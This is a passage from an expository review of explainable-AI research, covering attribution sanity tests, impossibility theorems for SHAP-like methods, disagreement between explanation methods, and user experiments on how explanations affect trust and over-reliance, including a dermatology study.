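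The critics undermine the use of one test, on one set of pictures, to judge a method in every setting, but none of them rejects the principle that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Recent medical results support them. In *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained networks on more than 870,000 electrocardiograms, or heart traces, and tested 12 attribution methods. When they scrambled a network that detected atrial fibrillation, most methods' maps lost all resemblance to the originals. The exceptions were Guided Backprop, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The plain gradient had passed the test on photographs in 2018, so a hospital can't assume that a method's result on photographs will hold for its own data.

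### What complete and linear scores can leave open

The tests above check particular methods for faults. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a broader result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*: methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail at common tasks even when the software computes every score correctly. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, as +12 and −2 added up to 10 kg in the clinic example. It is linear if each feature's score for a sum of models is the sum of its scores for the individual models.

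A loan model with a single input shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the baseline score is 40 and an applicant with a monthly income of €3,000 gets 60. Completeness forces the method to give income +20, since there is no other feature to share the difference. Now consider two models that both fit these facts:

- In model 1, the score keeps rising as income goes above €3,000.
- In model 2, the score has a bump and falls as income goes slightly above €3,000.

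The applicant asks whether earning a little more would help. It would under model 1 but not under model 2, yet the explanation is +20 for both. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because it lets us treat a single feature's part of the model separately.

This is what "no better than guessing" means. Any rule that uses only the +20 must give the same answer for both models. If that answer is always yes, it is right for model 1 and wrong for model 2. If a coin toss decides the answer, it is right half the time for each. More generally, in the worst case, a rule's rate of correct answers when the truth is yes and its rate when the truth is no can't add up to more than 100 per cent. A coin toss reaches that total without using the explanation.

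The remaining condition is that the class of possible models is moderately rich, meaning it includes models that can bend like model 2. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The clinic's program doesn't, because it only adds and subtracts. A person who knows this can work out the effect of any change. For example, clothing was 2 kg above average and scored −2, so each extra kilogram entered for clothing lowers the output by one.

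The theorem applies to three common uses of attributions: describing how a model behaves near a particular case, finding out whether it depends on a spurious feature such as a watermark, and telling someone which change would alter a decision (known as recourse).

The theorem does not show that SHAP always fails at these tasks. A real credit model's output may rise smoothly with income, in which case the score of +20 gives the right direction, but the applicant can't tell from the score that the model behaves this way. The scores do still account for the difference from the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, because their scores don't add up to that difference, but their exclusion is no evidence that they work. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since SHAP has both, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to summarise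 the theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. For the loan applicant, the question might be whether any income between €3,000 and €3,200 raises the score to the approval threshold. The bank can check by entering incomes in steps of €10. With many features, the tester samples a large number of nearby inputs, and one example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* needs about 20,000 evaluations. This takes little compute for a credit model, but it could be slow for a very large network or expensive for a customer who pays for each query.

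Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two steps, and someone still has to decide which changes are realistic. But the method gives a checkable answer to a stated question, and no single score can do that for every question.

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) proved that no attribution method can, in general, both point people towards a change that would get them the outcome they want and give similar explanations to similar people. Suppose a lender approves loans under €10,000 and over €20,000 but nothing between, and applicants will change their request by at most €5,000. Someone asking for €14,900 can succeed only by asking for less, and someone asking for €15,100 only by asking for more, so useful advice has to send these two similar applicants in opposite directions. Fokkema and colleagues discuss giving several explanations instead of one as a way around this problem.

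### Different explanations of the same prediction

People who work with these tools often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. It bothered them when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave a feature opposite signs. They didn't mind differences in the numbers themselves, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. One described a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for refusal and another counted it as a reason against refusal.

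Arends and colleagues measured how closely explanation methods agreed on heart traces, using a correlation in which 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no linear relation. Two closely related methods, a version of SHAP and a smoothed version of integrated gradients, had a correlation of 0.96. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM share a component but had a correlation of only 0.37. Correlations between methods from different families were all low, although all the networks were accurate.

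The methods often disagree because they measure different things. For model 2 in the loan example, the plain gradient is negative and integrated gradients give +20. Both are correct, since the plain gradient describes a slight rise from the applicant's present income and integrated gradients describe the whole distance from the baseline. A data scientist who knows this can choose the method that fits the question, but few seem to do so. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86 per cent of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

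Some of the variation between explanations is random. LIME creates its altered copies of a case at random, so running it twice on the same case and model can give different scores. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. Suppose two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Two models trained on the same data with different random starting points may predict equally well, while one relies mainly on income and the other mainly on the ratio. Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that, in such cases, no ranking of the features by importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same across retraining, and put every feature in a definite order. They found such instability in 68 per cent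 of 77 public datasets.

Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and to report ties between features that the average can't separate. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to know which measurements are informative, but less helpful for an applicant, because one particular model made the decision and may really have relied on income. An explanation that changes when the model changes isn't necessarily unfaithful, nor is a consistent explanation necessarily faithful. In the heart-trace experiments, SmoothGrad was the most consistent method across retrained networks, with a correlation of 0.82, but its maps still partly resembled the originals when the network was random, so some of that consistency probably comes from the heart trace itself.

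### Who chooses the explanation

If several explanations of a loan refusal are defensible, the lender can choose the one it prefers. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog report of a talk, distinguishes cases in which the provider and the user both want an accurate explanation from cases in which their interests conflict. Both want accuracy when a developer is looking for bugs, but a bank may not want to tell an applicant the real reason for a refusal, since the applicant might then make the smallest change that gets the loan. A model's owner can also make the attributions of a harmful model look harmless.

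*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) warns that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability", in which an organisation seems to have given its reasons, so nobody looks for the real ones. In one example, a bank tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been employed for longer and asked for a smaller loan, but doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she were a man. In another, the maker of a self-driving car attributes an accident to the state of the road and leaves out the car's delayed braking.

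These examples are difficult because each statement may be faithful. The bank's model would have approved the richer applicant, and no hiding or scrambling test would show that claim to be wrong. An outside auditor who can run the model has a better chance of catching the problem. The auditor can change only "female" to "male" and see whether the decision changes. This catches a model that uses sex directly, but not one that uses a correlated feature instead.

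Martens and colleagues base the warning on their experience and on invented cases. They have no figures for how often organisations choose explanations in this way, and they ask for studies of how frequent and serious the problems are. They call explanations vital and don't want to abolish them. They sympathise with legal proposals that would make developers disclose the risks of an explanation to regulators in advance, so that customers no longer have to judge its quality.

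### Readable models instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), arguing that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly. She argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right for 90 per cent of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and no applicant can tell which group they are in. A decision tree or a short list of rules avoids this problem because the model itself serves as the explanation.

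Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. In the best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and whose workings are secret. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

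One reply to Rudin's proposal is that often no readable model is as accurate as the black box. Krishna and colleagues note that deep neural networks tend to be more accurate than simpler models, and it is hard to imagine a short list of rules for reading the pixels of a mammogram. This limits the proposal more than it refutes it, since Rudin asks for a readable model only where accuracy doesn't suffer. So someone has to try building one before claiming that the black box is necessary, and a company that sells the black box has little reason to try.

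The argument that every explanation must be wrong somewhere is weaker, because it applies only to explanations that try to imitate the whole model. An explanation can also answer a single question. If a bank reruns its model with €200 more income and the model approves the loan, then "with €200 more income you would have been approved" is true of that model, however complicated it is. The applicant still has to trust that the bank hasn't left out something more important, which she could check herself if the model were a published list of rules.

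Readable models can also mislead people. The lasso, a common method for building a short weighted sum, may keep one of two correlated features and drop the other, and Caraker and colleagues count this among the most extreme cases of the imbalance. A loan officer can see exactly what such a model does and still wrongly conclude that the missing feature is unrelated to repayment. Some experiments have found that people were worse at noticing a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked. Rudin's case for readable models is strongest for decisions like credit scoring, where the inputs are a modest number of named figures and an applicant or a regulator has good reason to check the calculation.

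## How a reader turns an explanation into trust

Readers of a post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map or a paragraph of reasons, usually can't tell whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, because checking that requires access to the model. They can tell that the system has offered an explanation, whether it sounds right, whether they understand it, and roughly how much work it would take to check. Each of these can affect how much they trust the system and how often they act on its output.

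### The mere presence of an explanation

A system that gives reasons may seem more competent than one that gives none, whatever the reasons are. To test this, researchers use placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information, such as "the mass is malignant because the algorithm analysed the image". If people trust a system as much with these as with real explanations, the content can't have produced the trust.

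Experiments on placebic explanations, which contain no real information, have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one earlier experiment in which they changed trust as much as real explanations did, and another in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In a third, they raised trust only when people believed the explanation came from a human. The paper's own experiment, on chess puzzles, measured learning instead of trust. Participants did significantly better on tests after real explanations than after placebic ones.

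*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found no evidence that adding an explanation raises trust. The experiment used three classifiers with accuracies of 97, 76 and 3 per cent. Explanations lowered people's stated trust in the best classifier and made no difference to their trust in the worst. For the 76 per cent classifier, an explanation that poorly reflected the model lowered trust, while a more faithful one did not significantly lower it. The paper suggests that people expect a machine to reason as they do, and may be put off by a list of statistical clues even when it is accurate.

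In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they called "bogus" explanations, which sounded reasonable but had no connection with the system's answers. Eighty people read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision entries, heard a 20-second clip of each, and judged whether it had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system, which was right only half the time, and could change their answers. For half the participants, each prediction came with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

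Seven of the 40 people who saw these paragraphs changed at least one answer to match the AI, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only predictions. Yet the group with explanations reported slightly more trust (a median of −0.22 against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2). The study is too small to show that bogus explanations reduce compliance. The differences were not statistically significant, only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and both groups switched in an average of 8 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations had also been right more often before seeing any advice (70 per cent against 63), which gave them less reason to switch.

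Some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. However, no participant remarked on this contradiction, and most of those who answered a question about the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible.

### Plausibility and agreement with one's own view

People who can't judge whether an explanation is faithful can still judge whether it is plausible, by comparing it with what they already believe. This comparison gives little protection to someone who knows nothing about the subject. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health claims, cites experiments in which plausible advice led people to trust wrong information, especially when they lacked prior knowledge.

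People who already have a view may barely read an explanation that supports it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction from a table of grades, family background and finances, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Most participants also saw which data had counted for or against the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or a longer text.

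In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed it. Across the study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8 per cent of cases.

Carelessness is probably not the main reason. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone who saw it had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested. In general, people spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them as on one that didn't. Their quick answers were also more accurate, with 75.1 per cent of final answers that took under two seconds being right, compared with 66.8 per cent of those that took more than 20 seconds. Skipping an explanation that confirms one's own answer is a reasonable way to save time, but then nobody looks again when the person and the AI have made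 the same mistake.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48 per cent of the cases where it was right and 34 per cent of those where it was wrong. The text was the most persuasive format, but some readers found it almost equally persuasive in both situations:

| Readers of the text explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
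| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

All three formats gave the same kind of information, so the wording or the length may have persuaded participants. However, the formats were not all tested in the same round, which weakens the comparison. In the earlier round, participants saw highlighting or no explanation, and the researchers had chosen the AI's answers. In the later round, participants saw text or bar charts with the answers of a real model, which may have made its errors on different students.

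### A feeling of understanding

Readers who do study an explanation may come away thinking they understand more than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who turn to language models for personal advice, recounts Rozenblit and Keil's original finding that people felt sure they knew how everyday things such as bicycles and zips work, but became much less confident when asked to explain them in detail.

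Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who used SHAP scores. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. They saw explanations of individual predictions, such as whether a borrower would default on a loan, and tried to work out how the model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. *Irresponsible Counselors* reports that users in this research felt they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

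The illusion comes partly from what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) separately tested whether people understood what an explanation stated and whether they drew correct conclusions about what it didn't. The explanations people found easiest were those where they did well on the stated information and badly on the rest. The loan applicant's +20 for income is easy to misread in this way, as a promise that earning a little more would help.

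*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes adding explanations to prevent such misreadings. It also notes that the illusion can lead people to reject correct AI output as well as accept wrong output, because someone who misunderstands a model may see a fault where there is none.

Letting people ask questions may not prevent over-reliance. He and Aishwarya (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant that offered them in a chat. Chat users understood the system better and trusted it more, but users of both interfaces clearly over-relied on the AI. Over-reliance increased when a large language model ran the conversation. He and Aishwarya suggest the illusion of explanatory depth as the cause. That fits the results, but so does the simpler possibility that a fluent conversation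 persuades people whether or not they feel they understand.

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and told them the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. The students first chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a heat map or a written rationale. They could revise their choice at each stage and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

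| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanation also did not help in the cases that mattered most. Among 206 cases in which the student had first disagreed with the AI, students were right 33.7 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw the explanation.

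A rise of 0.2 on a five-point scale is small, and some of it may come from thinking about the puzzle for longer, since no group got another chance to reconsider without an explanation. The study also did not measure felt understanding in these stages. But it does show that people can become surer of their answers after an explanation without becoming more accurate.

### The cost of checking

A reader who doubts an answer may still accept it because checking is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat this as a choice between three strategies: accepting the AI's answer, doing the task alone, or checking the answer with whatever help the explanation gives. Each strategy takes some effort and has some chance of leading to the right answer, and people tend to choose the one that seems most worthwhile,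 often without consciously weighing the options.

Suppose an AI system names one of four exits from a maze and draws a route to it. In a small maze, a person might find the exit in five seconds and also need five seconds to follow the drawn line, so the line saves no time. In a large maze, finding the exit might take two minutes and following the line 15 seconds. Without the line, many people would accept the AI's answer rather than solve the maze themselves. With it, checking is quick enough to be worth doing, and a person can spot an error by seeing the line pass through a wall.

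On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer take much less effort than solving the problem. That may be why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In a reading test, for instance, a written explanation of the answer can take about as much effort to read as the passage.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 online workers. Their simulated AI chose the right exit 80 per cent of the time, close to the workers' own accuracy in a pilot. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a route that went through a wall.

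| What changed | How it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | Mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, with or without a highlighted route | Highlighting reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
| Difficulty of the explanation | Route highlighted on the maze, or written out as "left, up, right" | Less over-reliance with highlighting, in medium and large mazes |
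| Visibility of the error | Highlighting stopped at the wall, or turned blue after it | No over-reliance at all with the blue line |
| Reward for being right | 1 cent or 50 cents per maze | Less over-reliance with the larger reward |
| Price of the explanation | Full pay without a route, or lower pay with one | People gave up more pay for highlighting in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighting than for words |

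Most of the predictions held, but two failed. The researchers expected highlighting to help in the medium mazes too, but it made no clear difference there. They also expected its effect in the largest mazes to depend on how much a person enjoys demanding thinking, and found no support for this. The five studies are not fully independent, because the first three share many participants. The striking result with the blue line comes from only 15 people, in a study without preregistered hypotheses.

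The experiments with different mazes and different highlighting don't show by themselves that people were choosing whether to check, because a line that turns blue beyond a wall may be impossible to miss even for someone who doesn't intend to check. The reward experiment is better evidence. The mazes were equally hard at 1 cent and at 50 cents, but people followed fewer wrong answers for the larger sum, so at least some of their over-reliance depended on how hard they tried.

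The written routes also provide some evidence against the idea that any explanation raises trust. They were tedious to follow, and people who saw them over-relied about as much as people who saw no explanation. But the researchers had deliberately removed features that might encourage trust, for example by calling each answer a "suggestion", so this is a weak test of how people would respond to a commercial product.

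The maze explanations let a person check the answer itself, which most real explanations do not. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. A SHAP score offers no such proof, because the score of +20 for income can be correct while the model's prediction that the applicant will repay is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were ideal, and that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily tell a user whether a prediction is true. Their account therefore gives little reason to expect that a red patch over a breast mass will reduce over-reliance.

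### Written reasons for shapes and for arguments

Two further experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that the same kind of explanation can help with one task and not with another. The first again used visual puzzles. A hundred students, in five groups of 20, each solved ten puzzles, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group had no AI. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with one each of a text rationale, a heat map, or the model's probability for each option.

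Students without AI got 24.6 per cent right. The groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and the differences among them were not significant. Each AI group saw 80 wrong answers, and error recovery was 16.2 per cent (13 answers) with the text rationale and 37.5 per cent (30 answers) with probabilities. The test of error recovery across the four AI groups gave p = .055, just above the usual threshold of .05. With so few people, this result doesn't establish that probabilities are better, but it isn't a good reason to think the formats are equal either.

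The second experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students took part in four groups of 20, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six questions out of ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Error recovery | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Text rationale from the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
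| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The text rationale was best on every measure, and only its group beat the AI's own 60 per cent. About two thirds of the group's gain over students who saw the plain answer came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, and one third from correcting more of its errors. The group still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

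One possible reason for the contrast is that explanations of the puzzles are harder to check. To check a written claim about a grid of shapes, a student has to translate the words back into positions and patterns, much as the maze solvers did with "left, up, right". An LSAT question is already an argument in words, so a student can compare the rationale with it directly. Cohen and colleagues make a similar suggestion. The researchers also gave the models different instructions, asking for the logic behind the best choice on the puzzles but for a comment on every option on the LSAT. Those comments may have let students compare the AI's choice with the other options.

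Other differences could also explain the results. For the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, wrote the rationales, while a specialised image network produced the probabilities. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability, so its probabilities were a poor warning of errors. Cohen and colleagues say their experiments cannot separate these factors.

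All participants were students with a background in science or engineering, and the researchers did not calculate in advance how many they needed. The paper also reports identical test results for accuracy and error recovery in the LSAT experiment, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The researchers cautiously describe the lead of probabilities in the puzzles as only descriptive and present the work as an early foundation.

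### Causes other than trust

A common explanation of automation bias is over-trust: people follow a machine because they think it is more reliable than it is. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that trust is central but not sufficient. In one experiment with dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1 per cent of the variation in how much they relied on the system. In another, radiologists rated AI advice lower in quality but still relied on it.

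The effort a reader puts into checking also matters. In an experiment on hiring, people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling them the AI might be wrong led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect. They checked less when the screen showed a single matching score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions did not get worse.

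Making explanations shorter doesn't necessarily make them easier to check. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 1,403 people in which complex explanations increased mental load. In another, with 220 psychiatrists, simple explanations with little information were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. These findings are compatible if what matters is how quickly a reader can find an error, since a long explanation may hide the evidence of a mistake among other details and a very short one may leave it out.

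In an experiment in which 9,000 people identified aircraft, those who knew least about AI were reluctant to follow it, those with moderate knowledge followed it too readily, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it the right amount. A little training might therefore lead people to follow AI too readily, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

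Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias and attributed their results to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. In one, participants advised by an algorithm decided whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to dismiss low-scoring teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those with Dutch ones. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain why people follow wrong advice they say they distrust.

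Both tendencies may be real, but the most common measure in the review, agreement with wrong AI advice, does not distinguish between them. It counts people as over-reliant whether they give up a correct view to follow the AI or welcome its support for a prejudice. A warning that the AI makes mistakes might help the first group, but it may not help the second, who already ignore the AI whenever it disagrees with them.

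## What experiments with heat maps and feature scores found

People who see an AI's answer with an explanation often do better than people who work alone. That comparison can't show what the explanation contributed, because the answer alone might have helped just as much. A useful experiment therefore includes a group that sees only the answer. It also separates the results for right and wrong AI answers, because overall accuracy can hide over-reliance.

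In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made these comparisons with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

### Lay people judging moles

Each lay participant judged 12 photographs of skin, after a short lesson on warning signs such as an irregular border. They had to decide whether a photograph showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, which is an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of every participant's 12 images. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four kinds of support:

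- *Prediction alone:* the AI's answer and its confidence.
- *Heat map:* the answer with a Grad-CAM map.
- *Similar images:* the answer with three photographs that had the same label as the prediction.
- *Text:* the answer with a short list of reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that could read images.

The similar images and the text were bound to favour the AI's answer. When the AI mistook an ordinary mole for a melanoma, participants saw either photographs of real melanomas or reasons for diagnosing melanoma. The researchers told GPT-4V the AI's answer and asked it to explain that answer rather than make its own diagnosis.

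About half the participants answered once by themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heat map made almost no difference. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 0.9 points to the gain and 0.7 points to the loss, and the two groups did not differ significantly. In the visual puzzles of Cohen and colleagues, students who saw a heat map were also not significantly more accurate. One possible reason is that a patch over a single mole looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also suggest that a heat map takes effort to interpret, while a text gives the reader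 a complete account.

Participants lost 14.6 points when they saw a wrong prediction with no explanation. The wrong prediction itself therefore probably accounts for about two thirds of the harm, even in the text group.

The text had an additional effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the table. The gap between results when the AI was right and when it was wrong was 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with the prediction alone, and the difference between these gaps was statistically significant. The larger gain and the larger loss with text were not significant when tested separately. Before-and-after figures exist only for people who first answered alone, roughly 80 for each kind of support, and each of them saw only two wrong predictions.

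Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) and other accounts of the published version give the same figures for the text and the bare prediction. The figures for heat maps and similar images come from the preprint.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for how well they fitted the image and how much they would help with a diagnosis. Lay readers did not seem to notice differences in quality. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text raised their accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did and about 11 points more than heat maps did. When the AI was wrong, text that the dermatologists had rated highly lowered their accuracy by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did.

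People can give the explanation of a wrong answer a good rating because a true description can support a false conclusion. One photograph showed an irregular but harmless mole, which the AI called a melanoma. According to the text, "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the participants had just learned to look for it.

The overall gain also came almost entirely from people mistaking fewer ordinary moles for melanomas. With AI support, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on melanomas.

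### When extra persuasion pays

Whether text is better than the bare prediction depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, then

net change = a × gain − (1 − a) × loss

In the experiment, *a* was 10/12. For text, this gives 0.833 × 13.4 − 0.167 × 21.1 = 7.7 points, which matches the measured change. Compared with the prediction alone, text adds 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss. The two kinds of support are equally good when 4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a), which gives an accuracy of about 57.5 per cent. If the gains and losses stay fixed, the net changes at other accuracies would be:

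| AI accuracy | Prediction alone | Heat map | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| 57.5% | −1.3 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +2.1 | +3.1 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +5.4 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +8.3 | +11.7 |

When the AI is right 57.5 per cent of the time, people do worse with either its bare prediction or the persuasive text than with no AI. The bare prediction starts to help at about 63 per cent accuracy, and the text at about 61. By this calculation, if an AI is accurate enough to be worth showing, adding the persuasive text would lead to more correct answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a related point in Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. She says that a wrong answer hurt people more than a right one helped them, and that they gained overall because the model was very good.

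But the calculation counts all errors equally. Suppose being talked out of a right answer does five times as much harm as being talked out of a wrong one does good, perhaps because the person then ignores a cancer. Text would then beat the prediction alone only if the AI were right more than 87 per cent of the time, and the AI in the experiment was less accurate than that.

The gains and losses will also probably change over time. People who notice that an AI is often wrong may follow it less, which would shrink both. A more accurate AI would also make different mistakes, and the loss depends on whether people could have got those cases right by themselves. Xu and colleagues found that the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and worse when a picture contained something atypical or unexpected. If a better AI's remaining errors were mostly of the atypical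 kind, it could mislead people on more cases they would have got right by themselves.

### Physicians on a harder task

The physicians had to name the disease themselves, with up to three guesses, from photographs covering 34 conditions. The AI was right about 79 per cent of the time. The physicians' first guess was right in 11.5 per cent of cases without the AI and about 33 per cent with it.

| Support | Change in physicians' first-guess accuracy |
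|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 points |
| Similar images | +21.0 points |
| Text | +17.7 points |

The order for physicians is almost the reverse of the order for lay people, but none of the differences from the prediction alone was significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of support. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors because they check an explanation against their own knowledge, while lay readers use it to form an opinion.

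This experiment is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. Physicians who are right 11.5 per cent of the time can't become much less accurate. A physician who switches from one wrong disease to the AI's wrong disease has followed bad advice, but the accuracy figure stays the same. The experiment also had only about 19 physicians for each combination of support and order.

The physicians also failed to make the AI's diagnosis their first choice in more than half of the cases where it was right, if the AI was right in 79 per cent of cases and their first guess was right in 33 per cent. They may have resisted its bad advice partly because they were reluctant to take any advice. Their accuracy over all three guesses rose by 43.5 points, to about 60 per cent, so many probably listed the AI's diagnosis second or third, which would be sensible if they didn't fully trust it.

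To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students. The students were more likely than the physicians to count as "deferential", meaning they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. People who knew more about skin disease were less likely to be deferential, which supports the idea that knowledge protects people from following a mistaken AI.

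But the measure also counts people who would have been wrong anyway. Someone with an 11.5 per cent chance of being right on each of two images will get both wrong 78 per cent of the time unaided. This also affects the paper's finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Among lay people, the deferential group's unaided accuracy was 65.8 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for the others. Some of that gap comes from how the measure defines deference, because less accurate people are more likely to misjudge those images without the AI.

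Text did seem to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI. The second figure may be low partly because unaided physicians gave few correct answers for their confidence to match. For lay people, text made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

The other half of the participants saw the AI's answer along with the photograph, gave their diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the AI's answer hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, which differed by 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians.

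Xu and colleagues nevertheless say in their abstract that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. They base this on the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, the share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first. Among physicians who saw text, it was 19 points higher. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, lead author Orson Xu describes this as particularly strong deference.

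In the supplementary tables, none of the differences was significant for either group after adjustment for participants' backgrounds, and there was practically no difference between the two orders for physicians who saw the prediction alone. Random assignment makes the comparison between the orders fair, so the direction of the results is worth taking seriously, but the results are too uncertain to establish that order matters, especially for physicians.

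### Highlighted words from an AI no better than its users

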